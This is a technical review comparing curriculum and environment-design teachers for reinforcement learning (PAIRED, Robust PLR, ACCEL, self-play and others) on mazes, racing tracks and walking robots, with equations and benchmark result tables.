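Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, did without a generator. Before each episode, their teacher draws a set of candidate goals uniformly, and three separately trained value estimates predict the student's return on each. If δ(g) is the standard deviation of the three predictions for goal g, the teacher picks g with probability:

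$$P(g) = \frac{\delta(g)}{\sum_{g'} \delta(g')}$$

The estimates tend to be similarly high for goals the student has mastered and similarly low for goals it has no hope of reaching. They differ most for goals the student has only begun to reach. In mazes, the chosen goals moved farther from the start as the student improved. This filtering takes little compute because the teacher can score a goal without the student attempting it first. Using ten estimates worked no better than using three.

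The method learned faster than its competitors on most of 16 robot-arm, robot-hand and maze tasks. On two ant tasks from the Goal GAN experiments, it also needed fewer steps than Goal GAN. But that comparison is weak evidence about generating versus selecting goals, because uniform goal sampling also beat Goal GAN on those tasks.

The likely reason is the student's learning algorithm. Zhang and colleagues used hindsight experience replay, which stores an attempt a second time with a place the robot reached as its goal, so a failed attempt still provides an example of success. Their algorithm also reused old data, whereas the one in the Goal GAN experiments needed fresh data for each update. Other differences favoured Goal GAN, whose learning curve left out the steps spent on labelling goals. A fair test of the teachers would give them the same student algorithm and use goals with more than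 the ant's two dimensions, since random candidates are most likely to include good goals when there are few dimensions.

*TEACH* (Chaudhary and Behera, 2025) came closer to pure selection. Its teacher draws 1,000 goals once, at the start of training, and then favours those for which the student's predicted return has varied most over the last ten evaluations. Chaudhary and Behera compared teachers using the same kind of student, with hindsight replay, and reported faster learning than with value disagreement across 11 tasks, whose goals had between 2 and 15 dimensions. The tests used randomly drawn goals, so the gains did not depend on memorising the 1,000.

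The 15-dimensional task, in which a robot hand must bring each fingertip to a target position, is consistent with the arithmetic above. If each of the 15 parameters independently had to fall in the right half of its range, a set of 1,000 goals would have only a 3% chance of containing a useful one. Useful goals in this benchmark are probably far more common than that. Hindsight replay also lets the student learn from goals outside the set.

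### Asymmetric self-play

Drawing goals uniformly at random works poorly when a robot arm has to handle objects, because it almost never produces an interesting arrangement such as a block held in the air. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI let a second agent, Alice, produce the goals by acting. Alice moves objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes the goal. The student, Bob, starts from the same initial arrangement with the same robot arm and must reach that goal. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if he succeeds, plus small adjustments that discourage invalid goals.

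Every goal Alice sets is reachable because she has just reached it, and Bob could solve it by following her actions. She therefore can't earn reward by setting impossible goals, as an adversary that places walls can by sealing off the goal. When Bob fails, a better policy certainly exists, so rewarding Alice for his failures resembles rewarding her for his regret, but it doesn't require estimating the best achievable return. Language models that write their own problems need another way to check that a solution exists.

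The approach also avoids searching a large goal space directly. An object's position and rotation take six numbers, so a goal for two blocks has 12 dimensions and one for ten objects has 60. Plappert and colleagues argue that generative models such as Goal GAN have difficulty modeling spaces of this size and produce unrealistic goals. Florensa and colleagues had found that an earlier form of self-play was slower than Goal GAN in the much smaller goal space of the ant tasks, even without counting the attempts needed to train Alice.

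A reachable goal can still be too hard to learn from. Alice may build a tower and steady it with the arm, which Bob is unlikely to discover by trial and error. After failing, Bob therefore also trains to imitate Alice's actions. Plappert and colleagues tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks, none of which they had set as training tasks. Bob learned all four, but failed at all of them when trained without imitation.

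They also trained agents directly on a mixture of the four test tasks. Without a curriculum, these agents learned nothing. Gradually increasing the distance to the goal taught them to push and flip a single block, but even a combination of all the hand-designed curricula did not teach them to lift or stack. Unlike these agents, Bob had demonstrations to imitate, and Alice's goals were not enough without them, so the comparison supports self-play as a whole more than it supports Alice's choice of goals.

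Self-play requires a simulator that can return to the same starting arrangement for Bob's turn. Recent robot methods also use states known to be reachable. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) presents a teacher that selects intermediate goals from a grounded set, the existing demonstrations, to suit the student's current ability. Like self-play, this method depends on resets, in this case to the demonstrations' starting states. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs no demonstrations. It expands a set of practice goals outwards from the robot's usual starting point and a set of practice starts outwards from the final goal, steering the two sets towards each other.

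### Generating tasks and levels together

When both the task and the layout vary, a reasonable task can be impossible in a reasonable layout. For example, an agent can't open a red door in a room without doors. ATLAS, the method in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, generates tasks and layouts together. Its gridworlds have up to six rooms and 20 objects, and its tasks are sequences of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. When the generator draws the task and the layout independently, only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable.

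Each extra step reduces the share further, much as an extra parameter does in the arithmetic above. The table shows the percentage of solvable pairs in the largest layouts, which have six rooms and 17 to 20 objects. In the last column, the generator draws the layout first, then writes the task using only objects in that layout.

| Steps in the task | Drawn independently | Task restricted to objects present |
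|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 85.8% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 78.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 75.1% |

The restriction doesn't guarantee a solution, because a key may be present but locked away.

With independent draws, a student trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. Filtering by estimated regret worked far better, and nearly all the problems in its buffer were eventually solvable. Overall, 2.7% of pairs are solvable, close to the share for k = 5, so a batch of 4,096 draws contains about 110 solvable pairs, enough for a filter to select from.

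Agents learned faster at first with editing than with filtering and did better on the hardest problems, but by the end the two methods performed about the same on hand-designed tests. Editing worked best when the teacher could change both the task and the layout. Making only one change at a time, instead of the usual seven to ten, lowered performance by about 40%. Editing also performed well when it started from only one room, one object and one step.

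Restricting tasks to the objects present raised the overall share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Domain randomisation then scored about 92% on the hand-designed tests, matching filtering and editing, while the adaptive teachers gained only 1 to 3 points. When tasks could branch into alternative routes, domain randomisation did slightly better than filtering. Most of the adaptive teachers' earlier lead therefore came from avoiding impossible problems, which a designer could largely do with a simple rule about which objects a task may mention.

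## Mazes and racing tracks: a learned generator against curated random levels

The robot experiments did not settle whether a learned generator beats random drawing, because the students in the main comparisons used different learning algorithms. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues trained all students with PPO, in mazes and on racing tracks, and varied the source of the levels and the use of replay. They mainly compared PAIRED, the learned generator, with a new version of PLR that filters random levels.

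### How PAIRED builds a maze

PAIRED trains three neural networks: a generator, the student and an antagonist. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, a training round has four steps:

1. The generator starts with an empty 13 × 13 grid. It picks a cell for the student, a cell for the goal and then up to 50 cells for walls, one at a time. At each step it receives the unfinished maze, the step number and a random vector, which lets it build different mazes.
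2. The student and the antagonist each play the finished maze several times. An agent that reaches the goal at step M, out of at most 250, earns 1 − 0.9 × M/250. An agent that fails earns 0.
3. The teacher subtracts the student's average return from the antagonist's best return.
4. The generator receives this gap as its reward, and all three networks update.

Suppose each agent makes four attempts. The antagonist reaches the goal once, at step 50, so its best return is 0.82. The student reaches it once, at step 100, for a return of 0.64 and an average of 0.16. The generator's reward is 0.82 − 0.16 = 0.66. The reward would be 0 for a sealed maze or for one that both agents always solve in 50 steps.

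On average, the gap never overstates regret, because no attempt can beat the best achievable return in these mazes, but it can badly understate regret. The generator gets no reward for a solvable maze that neither agent solves, so the antagonist's ability limits how hard the mazes can usefully become. The gap can also be large when the two agents are equally good. If both reach the goal at step 50 in half of their attempts, the antagonist's best return is 0.82, the student's average is 0.41 and the generator's reward is 0.41. Like learnability, the gap therefore favours mazes with uncertain outcomes.

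In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dennis and colleagues proved that at a Nash equilibrium of PAIRED, the student's worst-case regret is as low as possible, provided that the generator and the antagonist also cannot gain by changing their strategies together. This condition is necessary because some Nash equilibria leave the student useless. Suppose the generator always seals off the goal and both agents always stand still. Neither agent gains by moving, because the goal is out of reach, and the generator gains nothing by opening the maze, because neither agent would walk to the goal. The condition excludes this equilibrium, since the generator and the antagonist would both gain if the generator opened the maze and the antagonist walked to the goal.

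Performance also fell in practice when Dennis and colleagues made this coordination harder by letting whichever agent was doing better act as the antagonist. They also tried a generator that went through all 169 cells in order and chose what to put in each. Students trained this way solved mazes with paths of about 2 steps on average, compared with about 15 for the standard design. They suspect that the untrained generator mostly produced impossible mazes, which gave it no reward to learn from.

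With the standard design, students solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze with dead ends in 18%. Students trained by domain randomisation solved neither maze.

### Robust PLR: learning from less data

Jiang and colleagues divided the teacher's work into proposing new levels and choosing old ones for replay. They called this family of methods dual curriculum design. It includes existing methods and a new combination, replay-enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED).

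| Source of new levels | No replay | Replay by estimated regret |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Domain randomisation | PLR, Robust PLR |
| Learned generator | PAIRED | REPAIRED |

In these experiments, about half of PLR's episodes are on new random levels and half are replays, and the student learns from both. In Robust PLR, the student still plays the new levels so that the teacher can score them, but only replays of levels in the buffer update its policy. This leaves the student with about half as much training data.

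The reason for discarding data comes from a theorem about equilibrium. Let p be the share of training that uses levels chosen to maximise regret, while the remaining 1 − p uses random levels. Let B⁺ and B⁻ be the highest and lowest possible returns, and R\* the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. At equilibrium, the student's policy π satisfies:

$$\max_{\theta} \text{Regret}(\pi,\theta) \le R^* + 2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

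The paper prints this as a lower bound that every policy satisfies, but its wording and proof give the upper bound above.

If returns lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound at p = 0.5, which is R\* + 1, holds for any student. At p = 0.95 the student is within 0.1 of the best worst-case regret, and at p = 1 the student matches it. Ordinary PLR would have to replay levels in 19 of every 20 episodes to get within 0.1, leaving few episodes for finding new levels. Robust PLR has p = 1 and still spends half of its episodes searching.

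An example adapted from the proof shows how random levels can harm the student. Suppose there are two special levels, A and B, and a great many ordinary ones. One specialist policy earns 1 on A and nothing elsewhere, and another does the same on B. Choosing between these two policies at random gives a worst-case regret of 0.5, the lowest possible. Two generalist policies each earn slightly more than 0.5 on one special level, nothing on the other, and slightly more than 0.25 on every ordinary level. If half of the training uses A and B equally and half uses random levels, a specialist averages 0.25 and a generalist slightly more. The student therefore learns the generalist policies, and its worst-case regret rises to almost 0.75.

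Robust PLR only approximates the teacher in the theorem, which always finds the levels with the highest regret. It keeps a buffer of a few thousand random levels, ranks them by rough estimates of regret and chooses some by staleness. On the racing tracks, staleness determined 70% of replays, so the scores mattered mainly for deciding which tracks entered the buffer.

### The maze results

In the main maze experiment, Jiang and colleagues allowed up to 25 walls and trained ten students per method for 250 million steps. They tested the students on eight kinds of harder mazes, most of them hand-designed. The table also gives the results of the racing experiment, which used 20 test tracks.

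| Teacher | Mean return, test mazes | Mean return, test tracks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR's maze score was 0.7 after 500 million steps, when it had made as many policy updates as the other methods had at 250 million. Its lead over PLR and domain randomisation was then statistically significant, although its students had played twice as many steps. The paths in the mazes it replayed grew steadily longer during training, even though the source of new mazes never changed. PAIRED was the slowest method, taking about 160 hours for 250 million steps, compared with 100 for the two PLR methods and 40 for domain randomisation.

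Both versions of PLR surpassed the results that Dennis and colleagues reported for PAIRED after 3 billion steps, and did so well before 250 million steps. The original generator could place up to 50 walls, which probably helped PAIRED, because even random mazes are better for training when they have more walls.

The number of walls also weakens the original evidence for PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues point out that the domain randomisation baseline in the 2020 experiments used only 25 walls. When they gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation. Domain randomisation did nearly as well as the replay methods, and all of them solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps.

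### PAIRED's slide into simple tracks

In the racing experiment, the teacher chooses up to 12 control points on a 10 × 10 grid, and the track is a smooth closed curve through that area. The student sees the track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. It earns up to 1,000 points for covering the whole track and loses 0.1 at each step. Jiang and colleagues tested the student after 5 million steps on 20 copies of Formula One tracks. Twelve control points cannot reproduce these tracks, so the test involved a distribution shift as well as new levels.

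Robust PLR averaged 534, compared with 477 for AttentionAgent, an earlier driving agent with a more elaborate network and 8.2 billion steps of training. However, the AttentionAgent figure comes from a single run. PAIRED averaged 19, and by the end of training its students could no longer drive the game's original, easier tracks.

*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happens. Early in training, the generator finds tracks on which the antagonist does much better than the student. After about 2 million steps, the tracks become much simpler, but the student still fails on them. At 5 million steps, the student cannot drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handles easily, even though both agents have trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

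The generator gets the highest reward for easy levels that only the antagonist solves. The method therefore relies on the student learning those levels, which forces the generator to move on to harder ones. If the student doesn't learn them, the generator keeps getting a high reward for the same tracks.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a different failure of PAIRED in a robotics task where the generator could change a joint's resistance during an episode. The generator made the task harder for the student than for the antagonist. It appeared to distinguish between the two agents, though the researchers did not fully establish how. A generator cannot treat the agents differently in this way when the maze or track is complete before either agent starts.

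### Adding replay to PAIRED

REPAIRED keeps PAIRED's generator but gives each agent its own buffer. Both agents play new levels without learning from them, and the generator learns from the gap between their returns. The agents train only on levels from their buffers. Since the generator and the buffers both favor high-regret levels, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is again as low as possible.

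Replay raised PAIRED's score from 0.2 to 0.4 in the mazes and from 19 to 293 on the tracks. But REPAIRED only matched domain randomisation in the mazes, and it had a lower average than domain randomisation on 19 of the 20 tracks, so replay mostly undid the generator's damage there without making the generator useful. Domain randomisation works fairly well for driving because the student earns points throughout each lap and some random tracks contain hairpin turns.

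The comparison between REPAIRED and Robust PLR is the most informative for choosing between generation and filtering, because both methods train only on replayed levels with high estimated regret. Robust PLR's random levels gave better results than REPAIRED's generated ones in both domains. The comparison isn't exact, because REPAIRED trains a second agent and the two methods used different scores on the tracks.

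### Did random search win because few dimensions matter?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that random search did so well because regret has a low effective dimension in some level spaces. They warn that random search may fail to find useful levels in more complex, higher-dimensional domains, where they expect better generators to matter more.

Both level spaces are large. There are about 10³⁴ ways to place 25 walls, a start and a goal in the maze, and about 5 × 10²³ ordered choices of 12 grid cells for a track. A maze episode lasts at most 250 steps, so Robust PLR tried at least about half a million random mazes in 250 million steps. That was enough to find good training material, so useful mazes cannot be extremely rare.

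This does not show that the effective dimension is low, because useful levels could be common even if usefulness depended on all 169 cells, and filtering would then work just as well. Measuring the effective dimension would require varying features of the levels separately and recording how regret changes, which Jiang and colleagues did not do. Their results with 50 walls are better evidence for a low effective dimension, because changing a single number had a large effect on domain randomisation.

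Jiang and colleagues also did not test the warning about larger spaces. They did not enlarge the maze or add control points, and their two domains differ in rewards, observations and physics, so comparing them cannot show a trend with dimension. Poor training of PAIRED's generator could also explain the result.

### Repairing the generator

Mediratta and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. In the mazes, the generator's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices, collapsed before training ended. It then produced a narrow range of sparse mazes, many of them empty. The researchers added an entropy bonus, a reward for varied choices, to the generator and both agents.

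The generator had lacked this bonus in the 2021 comparison. Dennis and colleagues got their best PAIRED results in the original transfer experiments with a generator bonus of 0.1, but Jiang and colleagues searched values only up to 0.01 in the mazes and settled on zero. PAIRED therefore performed poorly in the 2021 experiments partly because of tuning.

To keep the student from falling behind, Mediratta and colleagues also made it copy the antagonist. At regular intervals, they added a penalty to the student's loss:

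$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_A(a|s)\,\|\,\pi_P(a|s))\big]$$

Here π_P is the student's policy, π_A is the antagonist's, and D_KL measures how much their action probabilities differ in the situations the student meets. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the student. The table gives average returns on the Formula One tracks and the share of successful attempts in 12 test mazes after training on mazes with either 25 walls or a random number up to 60.

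| Version | Tracks | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| One-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Method without a learned generator | 531 (Robust PLR) | 64% (Robust PLR) | 61% (ACCEL) |

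The entropy bonus was the only change that helped in all three settings when used alone. The best version varied by setting, using two-way copying on the tracks, one-way copying in the sparse mazes and no copying in the mixed ones. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that two-way copying did not help in the sparse mazes because the two agents were already about equally good there. A designer would need many training runs to find out which version to use.

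The generator's strongest result is the 641 on the tracks, where this version beat Robust PLR on 19 of 20. Three of the tracks were also used to choose its settings, but those three alone can't explain wins on 19.

However, Robust PLR trains a single student, which has no second agent to copy. With the entropy bonus alone, PAIRED scored 498, slightly below Robust PLR's 531. PAIRED's lead therefore depends on copying, which can also help without a learned generator. Mediratta and colleagues replaced the generator with ACCEL's random edits and scored levels by the gap between the two agents. With one-way copying, this version succeeded in 79% of attempts at the test mazes over ten runs, compared with 75% for ACCEL itself. A fairer test of the generator would also give Robust PLR a second agent and let the two copy each other.

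These repairs do not address the delay in the generator's reward. Mead and colleagues shortened this delay in 2026 with a generator that builds the maze while the student explores it. The generator fills in new cells as they come into view, and its reward for each addition depends on what happens before the next one. It also no longer has to learn from choices about cells the student never sees.

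Mead and colleagues also changed the score, because MaxMC tends to miss the hardest levels. Their score, maximised negative advantage, compares the most promising point in an attempt with what followed. Suppose the student's value estimate starts at 0.3 and rises to 0.8 when the student picks up a key, but the student then gets lost and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the loss over the whole attempt is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. The full score averages such losses over different starting points and lengths. Because the value estimate can be too optimistic on impossible levels, they set the score to zero for any level the student has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that the student has yet to solve.

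With both changes, the generator matched or beat replay methods in small mazes, and its advantage grew with maze size. The new score also improved replay methods, so the gain was not due to the generator alone.

### A guarantee at equilibrium and a guarantee of reaching it

The theorems for PAIRED, Robust PLR and REPAIRED describe the student once training has reached an equilibrium. None guarantees that training will reach one, as Dennis and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both acknowledge. PAIRED's failure on the tracks does not contradict its theorem, because the student was still far from a best response to the tracks it was given.

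A game with two numbers shows how training can miss an equilibrium. One player adjusts x to lower the product xy, and the other adjusts y to raise it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take small steps of size η in the direction that helps them most, the updates are:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Each update multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1+η²), so the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Subtracting a penalty such as αy²/2 from the second player's payoff can stop the spiral if the steps are small enough. The penalty gives that player a single best choice for each x.

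Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, used the same idea to obtain a convergence guarantee. PAIRED's objective has no such structure, because both the student and the generator are neural networks. Monette and colleagues replaced the generator with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed, finite set Λ. The student has parameters x, and s is the vector of its scores, such as its regret on each level:

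$$\min_x \max_y \; y^{\top} s(\pi_x,\Lambda) + \alpha H(y), \qquad H(y) = -\sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

The entropy term H rewards the teacher for spreading its choices, and the temperature α sets the size of this reward. For a given student, the teacher does best by choosing each level with probability proportional to exp(s/α). If three mazes have regrets of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, a teacher without the entropy term would always choose the first. With the term and α = 0.5, the teacher chooses them about 65%, 24% and 11% of the time. As α grows, the teacher approaches domain randomisation over the set.

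The theorem requires the teacher to learn much faster than the student, so that its probabilities stay close to the best choice as the student changes. It also assumes bounded rewards, a smooth policy and a minimum probability for every action and level. Under these conditions, training finds a policy at which the slope of the student's objective, measured against the teacher's best response, is less than ε. The number of updates is at most of the order of:

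$$\frac{\Delta\ell^3}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2} + \frac{2\ell^3}{\alpha\epsilon^4}$$

Δ measures how far the initial policy is from the solution, and ℓ measures how sharply the objective can curve. For small ε the second term dominates, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many updates. A smaller α brings the objective closer to worst-case regret but slows convergence.

This is weaker than reaching the lowest worst-case regret. A nearly flat slope means that small changes to the policy would not help much, but a very different policy might still be better. The guarantee also covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one. Since Λ is fixed, the theorem applies to selection from a closed set of levels, whereas PAIRED and Robust PLR keep adding new ones.

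Unlike the method in the theorem, the practical version uses PPO and usually replaces low-scoring levels with new random ones. In small mazes where the exact regret was available, the regret version did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-MiniGrid, a gridworld with more varied tasks, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones only when it scored levels by learnability, which the theorem does not cover. In Craftax, a complex survival game, it worked better with a fixed set of levels than with a changing one. Monette and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a high share of random levels are useful in Craftax, where they come from the same distribution as the test levels.

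## Walking robots: terrain with eight parameters

A designer can describe the ground under a walking robot with a handful of numbers, such as stair height and gap width, whereas a maze on a 13 × 13 grid has 169 cells to fill. In the first large comparison on terrain with eight parameters, the editing method ACCEL did far better than random drawing, even though random drawing should have its best chance against more elaborate teachers when there are so few parameters. In a benchmark from October 2026, however, students that trained on easy random terrain, with no teacher adapting to them, did about as well as ACCEL's students or better on random test levels for four of the five robots.

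### How ACCEL edits terrain

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* tested ACCEL on BipedalWalker, a two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged robot. The robot senses its joints, its foot contacts and the ground ahead, and controls four motors. Eight parameters describe the terrain. Six set the smallest and largest stump height, stair height and pit width, and the other two set the number of steps in a staircase and the roughness of the ground. A random seed determines the individual obstacles.

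1. The teacher draws its first levels from nearly flat terrain, with stumps no higher than 0.4 units when the full range goes up to 5.
2. In about nine rounds out of ten, it picks levels from a buffer of 1,000, favouring those with a high positive value loss, and the student trains on them.
3. It copies each replayed level and makes three random edits. Each edit moves one parameter up or down by a small amount, such as 0.2 units for stump height.
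4. The student plays the edited level without learning from it, so that the teacher can score it.
5. The teacher updates the original level's score and stores the edited level if it scores well enough.
6. In the remaining rounds, the teacher draws new easy levels and scores them in the same way.

An edit is as likely to make the terrain easier as harder, so the terrain gets harder only because of which levels stay in the buffer. Raising the largest stump from 0.4 units to the 2 units used in one of the tests takes at least eight upward edits over at least three rounds, and the level has to score well after each round to stay in the buffer. A level that gets a tall stump too early tends to score low, because the student correctly predicts that it will fall.

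Random edits also worked slightly better than learned ones. In a maze experiment, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained an editor to produce levels with high scores. Students trained with this editor solved the test mazes in 74% of attempts, compared with 79% for random edits and 58% when extra random levels replaced the edits.

### The BipedalWalker results

In the main walking experiment, ten students per method trained for 30,000 updates. The test terrains were the original gentle course, a hard mixture of obstacles, and one course each for stairs, pits, stumps and rough ground. A return of 300 counts as solving a course.

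| Teacher | Source of new levels | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Learned generator | −3 |
| Domain randomisation | Full range | 61 |
| Robust PLR | Full range | 103 |
| ACCEL | Full range | 141 |
| ACCEL | Easy levels | 203 |

ACCEL led Robust PLR by 100 points. Editing accounts for 38 of those points, because ACCEL still led by that much, with a score of 141, when both methods started from the same random levels. The other 62 came from starting with easy levels. Parker-Holder and colleagues noted this, and found that the easy start made little difference in mazes, where ACCEL solved 88% of attempts without it and 90% with it. But they did not train students on easy levels without editing, so they did not measure how much the easy levels would have achieved alone.

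Easy levels may matter so much in this task because the robot loses 100 points when it falls. If most of the terrain is too hard, the student may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty, and so never learn to walk.

The comparison also gave each student the same number of updates but different amounts of simulation. With 16 simulators running 2,000 steps per update, 30,000 updates use 960 million steps of training data. ACCEL simulated 2.07 billion steps in total and Robust PLR 1.96 billion, because scoring levels also requires simulation. Domain randomisation doesn't score levels, so it used less than half as much simulation as either, which may explain some of its deficit.

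Later work tried to improve on ACCEL. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) kept ACCEL's editing loop but added two terms to the score, one for how badly a learned model predicts the student's next observation and one for how much practice on one level helps with others. It did better than ACCEL on BipedalWalker, but none of the comparison groups trained on easy random levels either. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) added a bonus for levels that lead the student into unfamiliar situations, which improved ACCEL's results on five of six walking tests. According to that paper, ACCEL tends to stay with a limited set of simpler levels on which regret remains high.

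### The quadruped benchmark

Gilewicz and colleagues added the missing control and moved the comparison to simulated four-legged robots. They trained students with fourteen curricula on five robots: W01-TEK (built at a university in Wrocław), Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 350 runs, all with PPO.

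Five of the eight terrain parameters set the slope, the height of bumps, stairs and blocks, and the width of gaps. The other three set the spacing of the bumps, the width of the stairs and the size of the blocks, and they have no effect when the corresponding height is zero. If θ is a level and θ_flat is flat ground, a single number d scales the level's difficulty:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

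At d = 0.25, for example, 4 cm stairs on a 16° slope become 1 cm stairs on a 4° slope.

Three of the curricula use random levels that do not depend on the student's results. Uniform randomisation draws levels from the full range. The first control draws levels the same way but shrinks them all to d = 0.1, so upward stairs never exceed half a centimetre. The second control gives each level its own random d between 0 and 1. If ACCEL beats uniform randomisation by no more than the first control does, its lead is not evidence that adapting to the student helped.

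The benchmark also includes the curriculum that robotics developers commonly use. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) designed it for thousands of simulated robots training at once, each on a patch of one terrain type at one difficulty level. A robot that walks off the edge of its patch moves up a level, and one that covers less than half the distance its speed command requires moves down. A robot that completes the hardest patch moves to a random level so the policy does not forget easier ground. They used this method to train a policy for uneven terrain in twenty minutes, then transferred it to a real robot.

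In the benchmark's version, each group of 32 robots shares a terrain and moves to a harder one when at least half of the robots travel a set distance without falling. This curriculum adapts to the student without a level buffer or an estimate of regret. It uses 256 terrains at each of 11 difficulties, so a student sees at most 2,816 levels in a run.

Each run had a fixed budget of simulated steps, 300 million for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. Steps used for scoring counted towards this budget, so the methods with a buffer trained on roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer steps than the rest. This makes the comparison stricter for ACCEL than the one on BipedalWalker. PAIRED and its variants simulated twice as many steps in total, because the second agent's steps did not count.

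### Easy terrain without a teacher

The table gives success rates for Go1. The held-out terrain consists of structured courses that no curriculum used.

| Curriculum | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Random levels, full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform randomisation | 34.9% | 3.9% | 30.2% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 4.1% | 37.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
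| Easy random levels | 61.6% | 13.2% | 38.6% |
| Mixed random levels | 61.2% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Hand-built terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 19.1% | 45.8% |

Robust PLR and uniform randomisation draw levels from the same source, so Robust PLR's 11-point lead at d = 0.25 comes from choosing among them. Training on easy random levels beat uniform randomisation by 27 points without any such choice. ACCEL beat it by 19, so its lead on this test is not evidence that editing or scoring levels helps.

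On Go1, even a robot that followed every command perfectly would travel far enough in only about 70% of attempts, because some commands make it turn. Methods that score above 60% are therefore close to the maximum, which leaves little room for differences between them.

Students trained only on gentle ground solved 13.2% of the test levels at full difficulty, compared with 3.9% for students trained with uniform randomisation, even though those levels come from exactly the distribution that uniform randomisation trains on. Their advantage at d = 0.25 is therefore not just due to the test levels there resembling the easy training levels more than the full-range ones. Presumably a student that falls on almost every level gets little useful experience from any of them. The terrain curriculum and ACCEL did better still at full difficulty, so moving on to harder terrain also helps.

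Easy levels had a similar effect on Barkour, raising success at d = 0.25 from 20.9% to 59.5%, and a smaller effect on Go2, raising it from 20.0% to 33.2%. On W01-TEK, uniform randomisation already reached 84.5%, and easy levels raised this to 90.2%. Easy levels did not improve success on Spot.

Filtering cannot easily recover this advantage, even with only eight parameters. A level counts as gentle here if all five of the parameters that set its severity lie within a quarter of the way from flat to their limits. A uniformly drawn level is gentle with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. On Go1, Robust PLR had enough steps to score about 21,000 new levels in a run, so it would have found around 20 gentle ones. A designer who knows which setting is flat can produce as many as needed by moving the parameters of random levels toward it. Knowing which direction in the level space leads to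 easier ground therefore matters more here than having few parameters.

PAIRED did worse than Robust PLR on four of the five robots at d = 0.25. Two possible reasons for its weak results in the mazes do not apply here. Its generator chooses all eight terrain parameters at once, so the reward does not have to be traced back through many earlier choices. PAIRED also had the entropy bonus that was missing from the 2021 maze comparison.

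PAIRED's score is probably a problem too, along with its generator. One variant keeps the score but replaces the generator with ACCEL's easy starting levels and random edits. On Go1, this variant solved 33.3% of levels at d = 0.25, compared with 53.7% for ACCEL with its own score. Easy starting levels are therefore not enough if the teacher's score then leads the student to unsuitable terrain.

### Held-out terrain changes the ranking

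The held-out set contains upward and downward stairs and slopes, trenches, waves and random blocks, each at four strengths. The strongest versions go beyond the training range, with upward steps of 8 cm compared with at most 5 cm in training. The test therefore involves distribution shift as well as new layouts.

On Go1, students trained on easy random levels fell to 38.6%, while those from the terrain curriculum reached 45.8%. The two groups had been almost equal at d = 0.25. A robot can learn to walk steadily on half-centimetre stairs, but it gets little practice at climbing. Comparing the robots shows how much of the remaining advantage a fixed mixture of difficulties can provide.

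| Robot | Uniform | Easy | Mixed | Terrain curriculum | ACCEL | Best of all fourteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 55.4% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 57.5% | 59.0% (ACCEL with larger edits) |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 38.6% | 42.5% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 45.8% (terrain curriculum) |
| Go2 | 20.4% | 23.8% | 27.4% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 33.4% (ACCEL) |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 42.8% | 38.3% | 45.2% (filtering by learnability) |
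| Spot | 9.9% | 8.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 17.1% | 23.2% (PAIRED with two-way copying) |

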